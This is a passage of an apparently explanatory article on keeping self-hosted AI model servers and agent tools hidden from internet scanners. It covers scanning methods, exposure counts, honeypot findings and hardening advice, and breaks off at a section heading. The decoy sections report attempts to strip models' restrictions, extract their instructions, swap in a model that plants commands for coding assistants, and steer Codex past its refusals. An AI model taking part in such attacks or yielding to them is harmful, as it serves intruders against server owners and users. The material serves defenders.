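# Hiding AI Models and Applications from Internet Scanning

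## How scanning finds AI services, and what being invisible means

Hiding an AI service from internet scanning means setting up its network connections so that only people its operator has let in can connect to it and, as far as possible, nobody else can learn that it exists. The service may be a language model on a rented machine, a chat page in front of one, or a tool that a model calls. Many operators leave these services open to requests from anywhere, on purpose or by oversight. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 320,102 publicly accessible services in April 2025. A stranger who reaches one that requires no login may be able to run prompts on the owner's hardware, copy or delete models and, if the software has a flaw that allows it, run code on the machine.

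### Addresses, ports and firewalls

Every machine on the internet uses an IP address, a number that routers (the machines that pass traffic along) use to deliver each packet. The older version, IPv4, has 32-bit addresses, which allows 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. The online tally *Global IPv4 stats* lists 607.5 million of these as reserved or unroutable, leaving about 3.7 billion. The newer version, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses.

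A server is a program that waits for requests, or the machine it runs on. Since one machine can run many servers, each request also carries a port number, from 0 to 65,535, that identifies which program it is for. Web servers by convention use port 80, or 443 for encrypted traffic. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, uses 11434. An endpoint is an address and port at which a model or application accepts requests. A setting in the program usually determines whether it accepts requests only from its own machine or also from the network.

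A firewall checks each packet against a list of rules and either lets it through or blocks it. It can block a packet silently or send back a refusal, but a refusal shows that something is there. Most firewalls also track connections, so they can admit replies to connections that began inside while blocking connections that begin outside.

Some IPv4 addresses, such as those starting with 10, are private, which means any organisation may use them internally but the internet's routers do not carry traffic to them. Machines with private addresses reach the internet through a translator that lends them a public address. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2023* (2024) explains that these clients can start an exchange with a server but not with one another. A model server on a home computer is therefore often unreachable from the internet, though nobody intended to hide it, until someone tells the router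 to forward a port to it. IPv6 removes this accidental protection. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *XMAP* that internet providers now give end users whole blocks of globally valid addresses. Only a firewall then prevents outsiders from reaching the machine.

We call an endpoint exposed if it can receive connections from any address on the public internet, whether or not it requires a login.

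### A scan, step by step

Scanning means probing large numbers of addresses to see which ones answer and what software they run. The best-documented tool is ZMap, which Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) built to cover all of IPv4 from one ordinary machine. To find every Ollama server, for example, a scanner would probe port 11434 at each address. Going in numerical order would send each network a burst of traffic, so ZMap shuffles the addresses. It takes the prime p = 2^32 + 15, just above the number of IPv4 addresses, and a number g whose powers modulo p run through every value from 1 to p − 1. It multiplies the current value by g, divides by p, and uses the remainder as the next address, skipping the few values that are too large to be one. With p = 7 and g = 3, the sequence runs 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and back to 1. Every value comes up once per cycle, in an order that looks random, and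 the program only has to store g, its starting point and its current position.

The scanner sends a SYN, the packet that asks to open a connection, to a port at each address. If a program is listening on that port, the machine replies with a SYN-ACK, which shows that the port is open, and the scanner ends the exchange with a reset. If the machine is there but no program is using the port, the machine normally sends a reset itself, which shows that the port is closed but also that the machine exists. Far more often, the scanner gets no reply. The address may be empty, a firewall may have dropped the probe, or the packet may have been lost. Hiding a server at a public address depends on the scanner being unable to tell these cases apart.

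ZMap can check replies without storing a list of the probes it has sent. It computes a code from each target address and a secret key for the scan, and writes the code into fields of the probe that affect the reply. It does not resend lost probes, and its makers estimated that a single probe per address finds about 98% of the machines that are listening.

An open port doesn't prove that a service is running, because intermediate network equipment often answers SYN packets where no real service exists (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024, *Ten Years of ZMap*). Scanners therefore have a second phase, in which they open a full connection and try to communicate with whatever is there. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, describe how Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, does this. Its scanners wait to see whether the server sends something unprompted, then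 try the protocol usually assigned to the port, then other common ones. A wrong guess can be as informative as a right one, since a mail server that receives a web request, for example, tends to reply with a mail error. Censys identifies the software by comparing the responses with just over 10,000 stored fingerprints.

AI servers are easy to fingerprint. Hou and colleagues catalogued the default ports, page titles and replies of 15 programs. Ollama answers a plain web request with the words "Ollama is running". vLLM, another model server, usually runs on port 8000, and the image-generation tool ComfyUI on 8188. A scanner can then request the list of installed models. If the server returns it, the scanner learns which models are available and that the request needed no password.

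Moving the server to an unusual port makes it less likely to be found, but doesn't guarantee that it stays hidden. Only 3% of web services run on port 80, so scanners have had to cover other ports too. Censys's developers estimate that it finds 98% of IPv4 services on the ten most popular ports and 62% across all ports.

### The arithmetic

The time a scan takes is the number of addresses, times the number of ports, divided by the probe rate. For one port on 3.7 billion addresses at 1.4 million probes a second:

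3.7 × 10^9 ÷ 1.4 × 10^6 ≈ 2,640 seconds ≈ 44 minutes.

That agrees with what the ZMap team measured in 2013 on an entry-level server with an ordinary office connection. They also tried rates from 1,000 to 1.4 million probes a second and found no additional machines at slower rates. The network link limits the scanning speed. The smallest packet takes up 84 bytes on an Ethernet link, including the required gaps, so a link of one gigabit a second carries at most 1.488 million packets a second. A link ten times as fast cuts the time about tenfold. In *Zippier ZMap*, Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) reached almost 15 million probes a second and finished a scan in 4.5 minutes. Li and colleagues report nearly the same times for their newer scanner, XMap.

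Scanning has since become continuous. Censys sends about 26.5 million probes a second around the clock. It covers roughly 200 ports on every IPv4 address each day, checks known cloud networks on 300 ports at least daily, and works through all 65,536 ports every nine months. The table shows how long each job would take if a scanner did nothing else.

| Job | Probes needed | At 1.4 million a second | At 26.5 million a second |
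|---|---|---|---|
| One port, all of IPv4 | 3.7 × 10^9 | 44 minutes | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Every port, all of IPv4 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5.5 years | 106 days |
| One port, one IPv6 subnet | 1.8 × 10^19 | 418,000 years | 22,000 years |

The last row is for a single subnet of 2^64 addresses, the standard size for one local network. Faster hardware will not make scanning it practical. IPv6 addresses are so sparsely used that a server at a randomly chosen address won't be found by someone who tries every address in turn.

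Scanners therefore sample IPv6 addresses or start from lists of known ones. XMap can hold part of an address fixed and vary the rest, for example by trying one address in each of the 2^32 subnets of a large provider's block. This is no more work than scanning IPv4, and it finds the routers at the edges of networks, but not a machine behind them whose address is hard to guess. Other scanners start from lists of known addresses, called hitlists. *IPv6 Hitlist Service* (Gasser, Sattler and colleagues, 2026) describes a list that had reached 5.24 billion addresses by May 2026, gathered from name lookups, traces of network routes and programs that extrapolate from known addresses. In a comparison with real traffic at a large European provider, the list held at least one address in 56.5% of the network blocks that were sending IPv6 traffic. This figure somewhat overstates the list's coverage, because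 each block contains 2^80 addresses and one known address is enough for a block to count. Only 8.8% of the blocks had a listed address that answered probes.

*Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (Tanveer, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that publicly listing addresses attracts more scanning. The team took unused IPv6 blocks that scanners had ignored and advertised them in several ways, one after another. In one block, scan traffic rose about tenfold when its addresses entered a hitlist, and about tenfold again when the team obtained certificates for names that pointed there. The number of networks sending the traffic hardly changed, and the same scanners were sending more of it.

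### Why an unguessable address still leaks

People use names rather than IPv6 addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates those names into addresses for anyone who asks. A scanner can try common names under a known domain. Tanveer and colleagues took 374 such names from freely available lists. A scanner can also buy passive DNS data, which record lookups made by other people's machines. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which 75% of IPv6 scan sources probed only addresses discoverable through DNS, although that count excluded the two main web ports.

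A long random name prevents guessing, but public certificate logs still reveal it. To offer encrypted connections, a website needs a TLS certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches for the site's name. In 2011, intruders broke into one authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves a certificate for Google. Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs where anyone can look for certificates that should not have been issued. According to *Uninvited Guests*, by Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, Chrome has required all new certificates to appear in the logs since 2018. Safari has a similar requirement. An operator who wants these browsers to open a page without a warning therefore has to make its name public.

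In *Certifiably Vulnerable*, Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly outsiders act on names that appear in certificate logs. They set up web servers with ordinary certificates under names made from 13 random characters. Such names are impractical to guess, since 13 lower-case letters alone allow about 2.5 × 10^18 combinations. The first lookup of a name came 23 seconds after its certificate was logged, and the first web request came after 84 seconds. Over about 200 days, the IPv6 server received some 2,700 packets, while an identical server received none because its certificate, which the team had issued itself, was in no log. The team acknowledges that 2,700 packets is a small volume, but the traffic is hard to attribute to anything except the log.

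The bots that read the logs are also mostly different from those that sweep addresses. Kondracki and colleagues issued 4,657 certificates for unguessable names, drew 1.5 million requests, and found less than 2% overlap between the two groups' addresses. An operator who avoids one group can therefore still be found by the other. A wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain, keeps individual names out of the log, but Pletinckx and colleagues found the missing names in passive DNS data. A private certificate authority leaves no public trace, but every device that connects must be configured to trust it.

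Device search engines combine all of this information. Shodan has run since 2009 and Censys since 2015, and Censys adds names from certificate logs, web redirects and passive DNS to what its own probes find. Someone looking for model servers can query these engines instead of scanning, as Hou and colleagues did when they took their whole count from a similar engine, FOFA. Closing a port does not erase the record. Censys removes a service from its current listings after 72 hours without a reply, but it keeps the history and continues retrying for 60 days. Durumeric and colleagues found entries more than three years old on a rival engine, and they acknowledge that attackers have used engines like Censys to pick targets.

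### Discoverable, reachable, usable

The word "invisible" conflates three properties of a service. A service is discoverable if a stranger can learn that it exists, reachable if they can open a connection to it, and usable if they can get it to do work.

In practice, a service can have some of these properties without the others. The unlogged IPv6 server in the certificate experiment was reachable throughout, but nobody connected to it because it was not discoverable. If a company gets a public certificate for an internal chat service at a private address, the service's name appears in a public log, but outsiders can't reach it. A model server with a good login is discoverable and reachable, but strangers can't use it. Being reachable still carries a risk, because the server's software has to accept a stranger's connection and interpret what the stranger sends before it can reject a login,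 and people without a password may be able to exploit a flaw in that code.

A service is hidden by default if it is not reachable, and as far as possible not discoverable, until its operator has authorised a specific caller. Keeping the address secret is not enough, because this prevents discovery only while the secret lasts and leaves the service reachable by unauthorised callers.

### One model server in five set-ups

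Take a small company with one Ollama server on a rented machine.

A server is open to all when it has a public address, its firewall admits everyone on port 11434, and it requires no login. Any stranger can then reach and use it, and a scanner can collect its list of models while scanning.

Adding a login only stops people without credentials from using the service. Scanners still see an open port and usually a recognisable refusal. Anyone can still try stolen passwords or look for flaws in the code that handles requests before the login.

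If the company moves the server to a private address, the server can't be reached from the internet, so address scans no longer find it. Its name may still leak through DNS or a certificate. All three properties remain for anyone already inside the network, including an intruder on a colleague's laptop, unless the company also keeps the login.

The server can instead keep its public address behind a firewall that drops all traffic until it receives a packet proving that the sender holds a key, then opens the port to that sender. Strangers cannot reach the server, and the address looks empty to a scanner if nothing else on the machine answers. A forgotten web page on port 80 would reveal the machine, though not the model server.

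In the last arrangement, the firewall blocks all incoming connections. A small program running alongside the server opens an outgoing connection to a relay, which sends callers' requests back over that connection. Callers can no longer reach the machine directly, but some of them must be able to reach the relay, which usually has a public name. If the relay forwards requests from anyone, the model is as usable as it was at the start, although the machine is better protected.

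| Set-up | Discoverable by a stranger? | Reachable? | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open with a login | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private address | Only through leaked names | No | No |
| Silent until authenticated | Not by scanning; names can leak | No | No |
| No inbound port | Server no, relay usually yes | Only through the relay | Depends on the relay's checks |

Practitioners disagree about which of these arrangements should be normal. Some would keep model servers on private networks. Others prefer a public address that doesn't respond until it receives a signed packet, or a server that only makes outbound connections. Still others would leave a gateway publicly visible and have it check the user and device behind every request. Supporters of more than one of these positions appeal to zero trust, the principle that being on a particular network grants no access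 and that every request needs its own authorisation. The dispute is about which attacks depend on reaching the server, how much of a burden each arrangement places on the people who run it, and how customers, partners and outside inspectors should reach a service that strangers cannot see.

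## How many AI services are exposed, and who probes them

In the broadest recent count, Censys found AI-related software on 267,915 public addresses in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025. The count covers 44 products, according to *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). Most of these machines are not model servers. n8n, a workflow automation tool that now often connects AI agents to other services, runs on 113,926 of them. About 54,000 more have a control panel for OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI agent, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026).

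OpenClaw accounts for about half of the growth. Its first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026, so there were no panels to find in October 2025. Without OpenClaw, the total rose 30% in nine months, from 164,088 to about 214,000 (somewhat more if some OpenClaw machines also run another listed product). Exposed industrial control systems, which Censys also tracks, grew much more slowly, by about 4% in two and a half years.

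Censys's growth rate is more reliable than its totals. In a July preview of the same report, Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000. The final totals differ, but both versions show a rise of just over 60%. Censys may have removed decoys or misidentified machines before the final version, as it did in August with industrial control systems that it judged unlikely to be real. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells tools for managing exposure, as Hinton notes in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (2026).

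Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 services in April 2025, but they looked for different software, so their higher total doesn't show that exposure has since fallen. They did not look for n8n, but their total includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use for all kinds of data work, and 4,526 pages from FastAPI, a general tool for building web interfaces. Almost half of the total, 155,423, were Ollama servers.

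### Counting Ollama servers

Several groups have counted Ollama servers, so their methods can be compared on a single program. *Silent Brothers* describes a joint study by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security software company SentinelOne. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack (2026) repeated a Shodan search that Talos, Cisco's security research group, had run seven months earlier. The security blog CyberDesserts (2026) compares Shodan's results with those of Censys in *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure*. NewMaxx (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Cyera in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the most recent count, by Rapid7, which sells vulnerability-management software.

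| Who counted | When | Ollama servers | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 155,423 | FOFA index |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 | Every address seen at least once |
| Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 | Shodan index |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Same Shodan query |
| CyberDesserts | 11 May 2026 | 25,000–30,000 | Shodan and Censys indexes |
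| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | Company estimate |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | One-day scan that read model lists |

The largest figure is more than 260 times the smallest. Real growth accounts for very little of that.

SentinelLABS's figure is high because it is cumulative. It counts every host seen over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of the 7.23 million observations. Some of the one-time hosts were probably the same machines at new addresses. Over half of all hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers, which often change their customers' addresses. A server that got a new address every week would count as 42 hosts by the end of the study.

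The same data suggest that roughly 25,000 servers were reachable on a typical day, a seventh of the headline figure and close to what Shodan and Censys listed the following spring. This estimate assumes that Censys recorded each server about once a day while it was online, which seems likely because a host in the core averaged about 240 observations over the 293 days. The data contain about 24,700 observations a day in total.

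When insecurestack repeated the Talos query, the number of results had risen 22-fold in seven months. If about 25,000 servers were already online in 2025, most of that increase probably came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. insecurestack accepts that Shodan had improved but argues that this can't explain the whole increase. Search engines can also be slow to list a new machine. When CyberDesserts put 13 fake AI services online for 72 hours, Censys listed six of them in that time and Shodan listed one.

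Old entries, by contrast, inflate the count. FOFA's figure of 155,423 is given for a single date, but if its index keeps stale entries, as one of Censys's rivals did, the figure may be closer to a cumulative total than to a one-day count. Cyera's 300,000 is about ten times the other figures from the same month, and no other count supports it as the number of servers online at once.

Scanners also use different methods to identify Ollama servers. Some look for a banner, which is text identifying the server's software, and miss servers that don't send one. Fingerprinting finds more of those servers. Requesting the list of models finds only servers that provide it without a login. Rapid7 used the model lists, which may be part of the reason its figure is so low, but probably not the whole reason. Germany came first in Rapid7's results with 1,306 servers, ahead of China and the United States,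 whereas insecurestack's search in April had put Germany third with 3,550. Rapid7 may have missed many servers in China and the United States, perhaps because networks there block its probes.

Finally, some of the servers are decoys that security companies and researchers run to imitate Ollama, and a scanner that only reads a reply can't easily tell them from real ones. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* relays a warning from Rapid7 that exposure figures should leave out likely decoys. It is unclear how many decoys there are, so their effect on the figures is hard to judge.

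An estimate of roughly 8,000 to 30,000 open Ollama servers on a single day is consistent with most of the evidence. The six-figure totals are better read as the number of addresses where someone left a server open at some point.

### Tool servers and agents

Counts of the software around models, such as MCP servers, are newer and less settled. These servers give AI models tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 such services on 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026. By 6 May, Censys had found more than 21,000. The actual number probably didn't grow that fast, because Censys had only started looking for them on 24 April and was still building its list.

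The total also depends on whether one counts addresses or services. One address led to 177 different services, apparently because it was a front end for many machines. About 38% of the services answered only if the request included the right hostname, so a scanner that uses only IP addresses would miss them.

Censys's scanner opened a session with each server and requested a list of what it offered, but did not use any of it. Of the 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool. Censys classed 1,056 as giving access to a database and 687 as giving control over the machine itself, for example by running commands. About 90 had a tool with a name like "run_command". None of the services required a login to provide these lists. The tools may not all work, since some servers may be abandoned experiments and others may require a key when someone tries to use a tool. One server, named "prod-corp-mcp-server",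 offered database settings and what looked like API keys for 18 machines, but Censys concluded it was most likely a decoy or a test.

OpenClaw shows how fast exposure can change and how easily a different counting method can be mistaken for a real change. Censys found two exposed control panels six days after the January release and 85,478 on 7 April. SecurityScorecard had reported 135,000 exposed instances in February. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) counted 63,070 in Censys's data on 31 March and took the 53% drop as a sign that owners were responding to warnings. But its query covered only four ports and entries that Censys had checked since the previous day. Censys's own 7 April figure was a third higher, so the narrower search probably explains part of the apparent clean-up.

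Exposure seems to have fallen after that, from 85,478 panels in April to about 54,000 in July. CyberDesserts cautions that a panel drops out of the count when its owner closes the port, even if the owner changes nothing else. The agent keeps the permissions it had. Thousands of the OpenClaw machines also run a database.

### What a scan cannot show

Censys says in its report that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised. A scanner receives only what the server sends back. Censys could read the version number of 89% of exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those run a release with at least one critical flaw. But some of these flaws can be exploited only with particular settings, which the version number does not show.

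Scans also don't reliably show how many services require a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private connections, examined 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and found an HTTP login gate on only 2%. With an HTTP gate, the web server itself rejects any request without a password. Many applications use their own login page instead, so the other 98% were not necessarily open to strangers.

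A similar problem affects SentinelLABS's finding that over 48% of Ollama hosts advertise tool calling. The tool-calling label shows only that the installed model can write requests to use tools. SentinelLABS treats it as a sign that the hosts can run code and use outside systems, but separate software has to carry out the requests, and the label doesn't show whether any is connected to the model.

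It is hard to tell even whether anyone uses a server. About 20% of the roughly 1,100 servers Talos found were hosting models that outsiders could use, according to *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) by Tailscale, which sells private networking. insecurestack asked 254 servers in the European Union which models they had in memory and found that 8–12% had one loaded at any given time, day or night. insecurestack takes this to mean that people are using and paying for these machines. That seems fair, but a loaded model only shows recent use, and the user may have been an outsider.

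Scanners also learn little about a server's owner from its address. insecurestack points out that a rented server running a Llama model could be a student's project or part of a bank's customer service. A scan can't distinguish the two, although different laws may apply and an intruder could do more damage in one case than the other. SentinelLABS could not determine the network type for 16–19% of the hosts it studied.

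### Traces that strangers leave

Strangers have left traces in the model lists of some real servers. Anyone can download a model onto an Ollama server that has no login, or create one there under a new name, and the name then appears in the server's list. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 checked these lists in its November scan and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%).

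| What the model list contained | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some including the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models downloaded from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway download sites | 1,721 |
| Models named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, probably small models under false names | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files such as the system's password file | 55 |

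One server can carry several of these markers. The downloads are the easiest to explain. Someone tells the server to fetch a model from a machine they control and checks whether it connects. A connection shows that the server accepts commands from strangers and can reach the internet. Some of the markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners had either not noticed them or stopped maintaining the machines.

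The encoded file paths are more worrying, because whoever put them there was after passwords, cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's own private key. Rapid7 could not tell whether any of these attempts worked, because it only read the lists and did not know which version of Ollama each server was running.

An open server may also cost its owner money. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud instead of on the machine. If the owner had signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use that account through the open server. This would be LLMjacking, the use of someone else's model or AI account without permission. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many servers were signed in, and it found no proof that anyone had run up a bill this way.

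The 54.8% could be too high, because owners sometimes give models odd names themselves and any decoys among the 7,675 would attract and keep such traces. It could also be too low, because an intruder can delete an entry and someone who only sends prompts adds nothing to the list.

### What decoy servers record

Decoys give a fuller picture of what strangers try. Vectoral, which sells fraud screening to companies that offer AI models, put 14 decoys online in late October 2026. They imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM (a gateway that passes requests on to other models), and each looked as if its owner had forgotten to require a login. Over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, or about 1,100 requests per decoy per day. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) sorts the requests by type.

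| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory (model lists, versions, health checks) | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Looking for passwords, keys and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacks on software the decoys did not run | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Using the model | 5.8% | 630 |
| Attempts to remove a model's restrictions or extract its instructions | 1.8% | 32 |
| Looking for MCP and other agent tool servers | 1.4% | 2,161 |
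| Tampering with models or settings | 0.7% | 342 |

Some addresses appear in several rows. The two columns give quite different impressions, because a few busy clients can dominate the requests. Probes for tool servers made up only 1.4% of requests but came from 19% of the addresses. (Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of these requests. But 1.4% of the total is about 6,000, so the table is probably right to call them addresses.)

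Only about 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate anything, and many of those were checking what they had found. The most common prompt was a riddle about how many sheep are left in a barn. The numbers in the riddle changed each time, so a decoy with a fixed answer would get it wrong. Other clients asked the model to name itself. One client sent the same multiplication 6,408 times, equal to about a quarter of the requests in the "using the model" row.

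A smaller group wanted control of the server. About 40 requests tried to create a model "from" a system file, much like the encoded paths Rapid7 found on real machines. Three senders tried to use the download function to scan the network behind the decoy. Lenhard was most interested in attempts to replace the model with another. An attacker who controls a model's answers could insert commands for a coding assistant to run on its user's computer.

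Only 3% of the addresses that visited Vectoral's decoys tried to tamper with anything, while more than half of the open servers in Rapid7's scan carried traces of strangers. The two findings are consistent because one persistent scanner can leave traces on every server it finds.

The time scanners take to find an exposed server is less certain. Lenhard concludes that they will find an open model server within minutes, but the article reports only when the first malicious request arrived, which was within five hours. An ordinary probe may well have come sooner.

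In CyberDesserts' 72-hour experiment, seven coordinated addresses produced 75.7% of the traffic, which suggests that a handful of operators send most of it. These addresses tried the same 491 paths on every open port, whatever software the port seemed to run, and looked for MCP servers on eight ports. Across all the scanners, about 80% of the probes for AI software went to nonstandard ports. Moving Ollama off port 11434 would therefore give little protection against scanners like these.

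The blog saw no attacks aimed specifically at AI software. Attackers mostly looked for passwords and cloud keys in files that misconfigured web servers leave readable. CyberDesserts divides the scanners into five classes and considers only these credential hunters clearly malicious. It classes the rest as commercial or research scanners. This judgement relies partly on the names in the scanners' requests, which anyone can fake. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes scanners that pose as those companies' web crawlers while searching for leaked secrets.

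A scanner's list of exposed services can also help someone else abuse them. One scanner in the CyberDesserts data identified itself while listing the available models, then sent prompts a second or two later without identifying itself. Another group seemed to take targets from Shodan and rescan them from its own machines. The 6% of addresses that requested output from Vectoral's decoys may therefore understate how many of the cataloged services are eventually used.

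Much of this probing is indiscriminate. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) reviewed 14 days of logs from a small web host with a WordPress site and a few other low-traffic sites. Even this host received probes for MCP servers and AI assistant credentials.

Other decoy operators have focused on more hostile visitors. GreyNoise (2026), which sells data on internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. This figure can't be compared with Vectoral's because it counts sessions, not requests. In one of the two campaigns GreyNoise highlighted, attackers used Ollama's download function to make servers connect to machines they controlled. This kind of test leaves the traces Rapid7 found. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related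 Systems* (2026) reports that analysts believe the main aim was reconnaissance for later attacks.

A few visitors have gone beyond reconnaissance. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs (2026), the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, watched three operators use its decoys as free models for hacking tools. Two were running Strix and HexStrike AI, which carry out penetration tests (trial break-ins) on their own. The third was using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to help take apart web software, with instructions meant to stop it from refusing. Sekoia, which sells security monitoring, set up a fake server for Flowise, a program for building AI agents. One intruder stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse its agent.

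Hacking tools of this kind are often exposed themselves. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet daily, looks for 15 of them. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed installations on 23 November 2026, up from just under 3,700 the day before. Some belong to security teams testing their own systems. But in the two weeks up to that date, more than 80 addresses running such tools also sent traffic to Shadowserver's decoys.

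## The case for private networks

A model server typically serves one application or one team, and only the application has to be open to customers. Supporters of private networks therefore conclude that the model server should have no public address. Scanners can't probe a machine that the internet's routers have no route to. A newly discovered flaw in the server's software is also less urgent, because an attacker has to get into the network before exploiting it.

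The argument is strongest for software with no defences of its own. Ollama's local API requires no login, as Cornelißen points out, so only the network keeps strangers out. Ray, which spreads AI workloads over many machines, also relies on its operator to provide a safe network.

### What governments advise

Government agencies have pressed organisations to reduce what they expose, and AI has made the advice more urgent. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about AI hacking tools such as HexStrike, titled *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. It reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the attackers use familiar techniques against familiar flaws, but they work faster and reach more organisations. The first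 action CISA lists is limiting internet-facing assets. CISA doesn't say how many of the incidents began at an exposed AI service, so the alert supports reducing exposure in general more than hiding models in particular.

CISA's *Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance* (2025 or earlier) describes how an organisation can reduce its exposure. The organisation lists everything it has on the internet, optionally using search engines such as Shodan and Censys, and decides whether each item needs to be there. It removes or restricts the items that don't. For the rest, it changes passwords, installs current patches, sets up monitoring and, where possible, adds multifactor authentication. It repeats the process regularly because new exposures keep appearing.

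The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice for a different reason. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argues in the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* that skilled people with AI can now exploit years of neglected software problems at scale. The NCSC expects a rush of updates as these flaws come to light, and Computer Weekly reports that the agency wants security teams to start at the edge of the network and work inwards. Check Point's *The NCSC patch wave is coming* quotes Whitehouse telling all organisations to minimise their internet-facing attack surfaces. Check Point, which sells firewalls, adds that some old systems can't receive updates. Taking those systems off the internet is one of the few options left.

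Guidance written for AI focuses more on containing damage. The US National Security Agency (NSA) produced *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI systems that an organisation runs but didn't develop, and SecurityWeek lists protecting the deployment network among its topics. In May 2026, most of the same agencies published guidance on AI agents. They recommend isolating agents and dividing networks into segments so that one compromised agent can't easily affect the rest. The NSA encourages organisations that use agents, including those in the defence sector, to adopt these measures.

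None of this guidance rules out a public address for an AI service. CISA asks whether exposure is necessary, and a company with a public chatbot can reasonably answer that it is. Even CISA's binding order, *BOD 23-02*, gives US federal civilian agencies a choice when they find certain management interfaces (the pages and ports that administrators use to configure equipment) open to the internet. Within 14 days, they must either move the interface to an internal network or put zero-trust access control in front of it.

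### Listening only on the machine itself

The simplest way to keep a model private is to let it accept connections only from its own machine. Ollama does this by default by listening on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address. Packets sent to that address never leave the machine. An administrator can still use the model from elsewhere through SSH, an encrypted remote-login protocol that can carry other connections, but the machine's SSH port then has to be reachable.

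Thousands of Ollama servers are therefore open to the internet because somebody changed the program's default setting, or installed Ollama in a way that changed it. Setting the variable OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama listen on all of the machine's IPv4 addresses. People often do this so that a second computer at home or in the office can use the model. On a rented server with a public address, the same setting opens the model to the internet unless a firewall blocks outside connections.

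Running Ollama in Docker can expose it in a less obvious way. Docker runs programs in containers, which are isolated from the rest of the machine and have their own network addresses. Ollama has to listen on more than loopback to be reachable from outside its container, so the safe default no longer applies. The operator then publishes a port, which tells Docker to pass connections from a port on the host machine to one in the container. Ollama's own Docker example does this with `-p 11434:11434`. Cornelißen warns that this option makes the port reachable at all of the host's addresses, and that blocking it in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help.

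The reason is the order in which Linux processes a packet. When a packet for port 11434 arrives, Docker's rules first replace its destination with the container's address. Linux then treats the packet as traffic to forward to another machine. The ufw rule that blocks port 11434 applies only to traffic for the host itself, so Linux never checks the packet against that rule. The operator can therefore see the port listed as blocked in the firewall's status while the model server is still open.

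The safe version is `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`, which names the host address, the host port and the container port in that order. Docker then accepts connections only from the host. In versions before 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could still connect, so the operator should update Docker too. A cloud provider's firewall adds further protection. It filters traffic before it reaches the machine, so Docker can't bypass it.

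Cornelißen suggests testing from a different network, such as a phone hotspot, by requesting the server's list of models. If the server returns a list, even an empty one, it is open. A timeout suggests the server is closed but does not prove it, because the model may still be reachable over IPv6, on another port, or through a forgotten proxy or tunnel.

### Removing the public address

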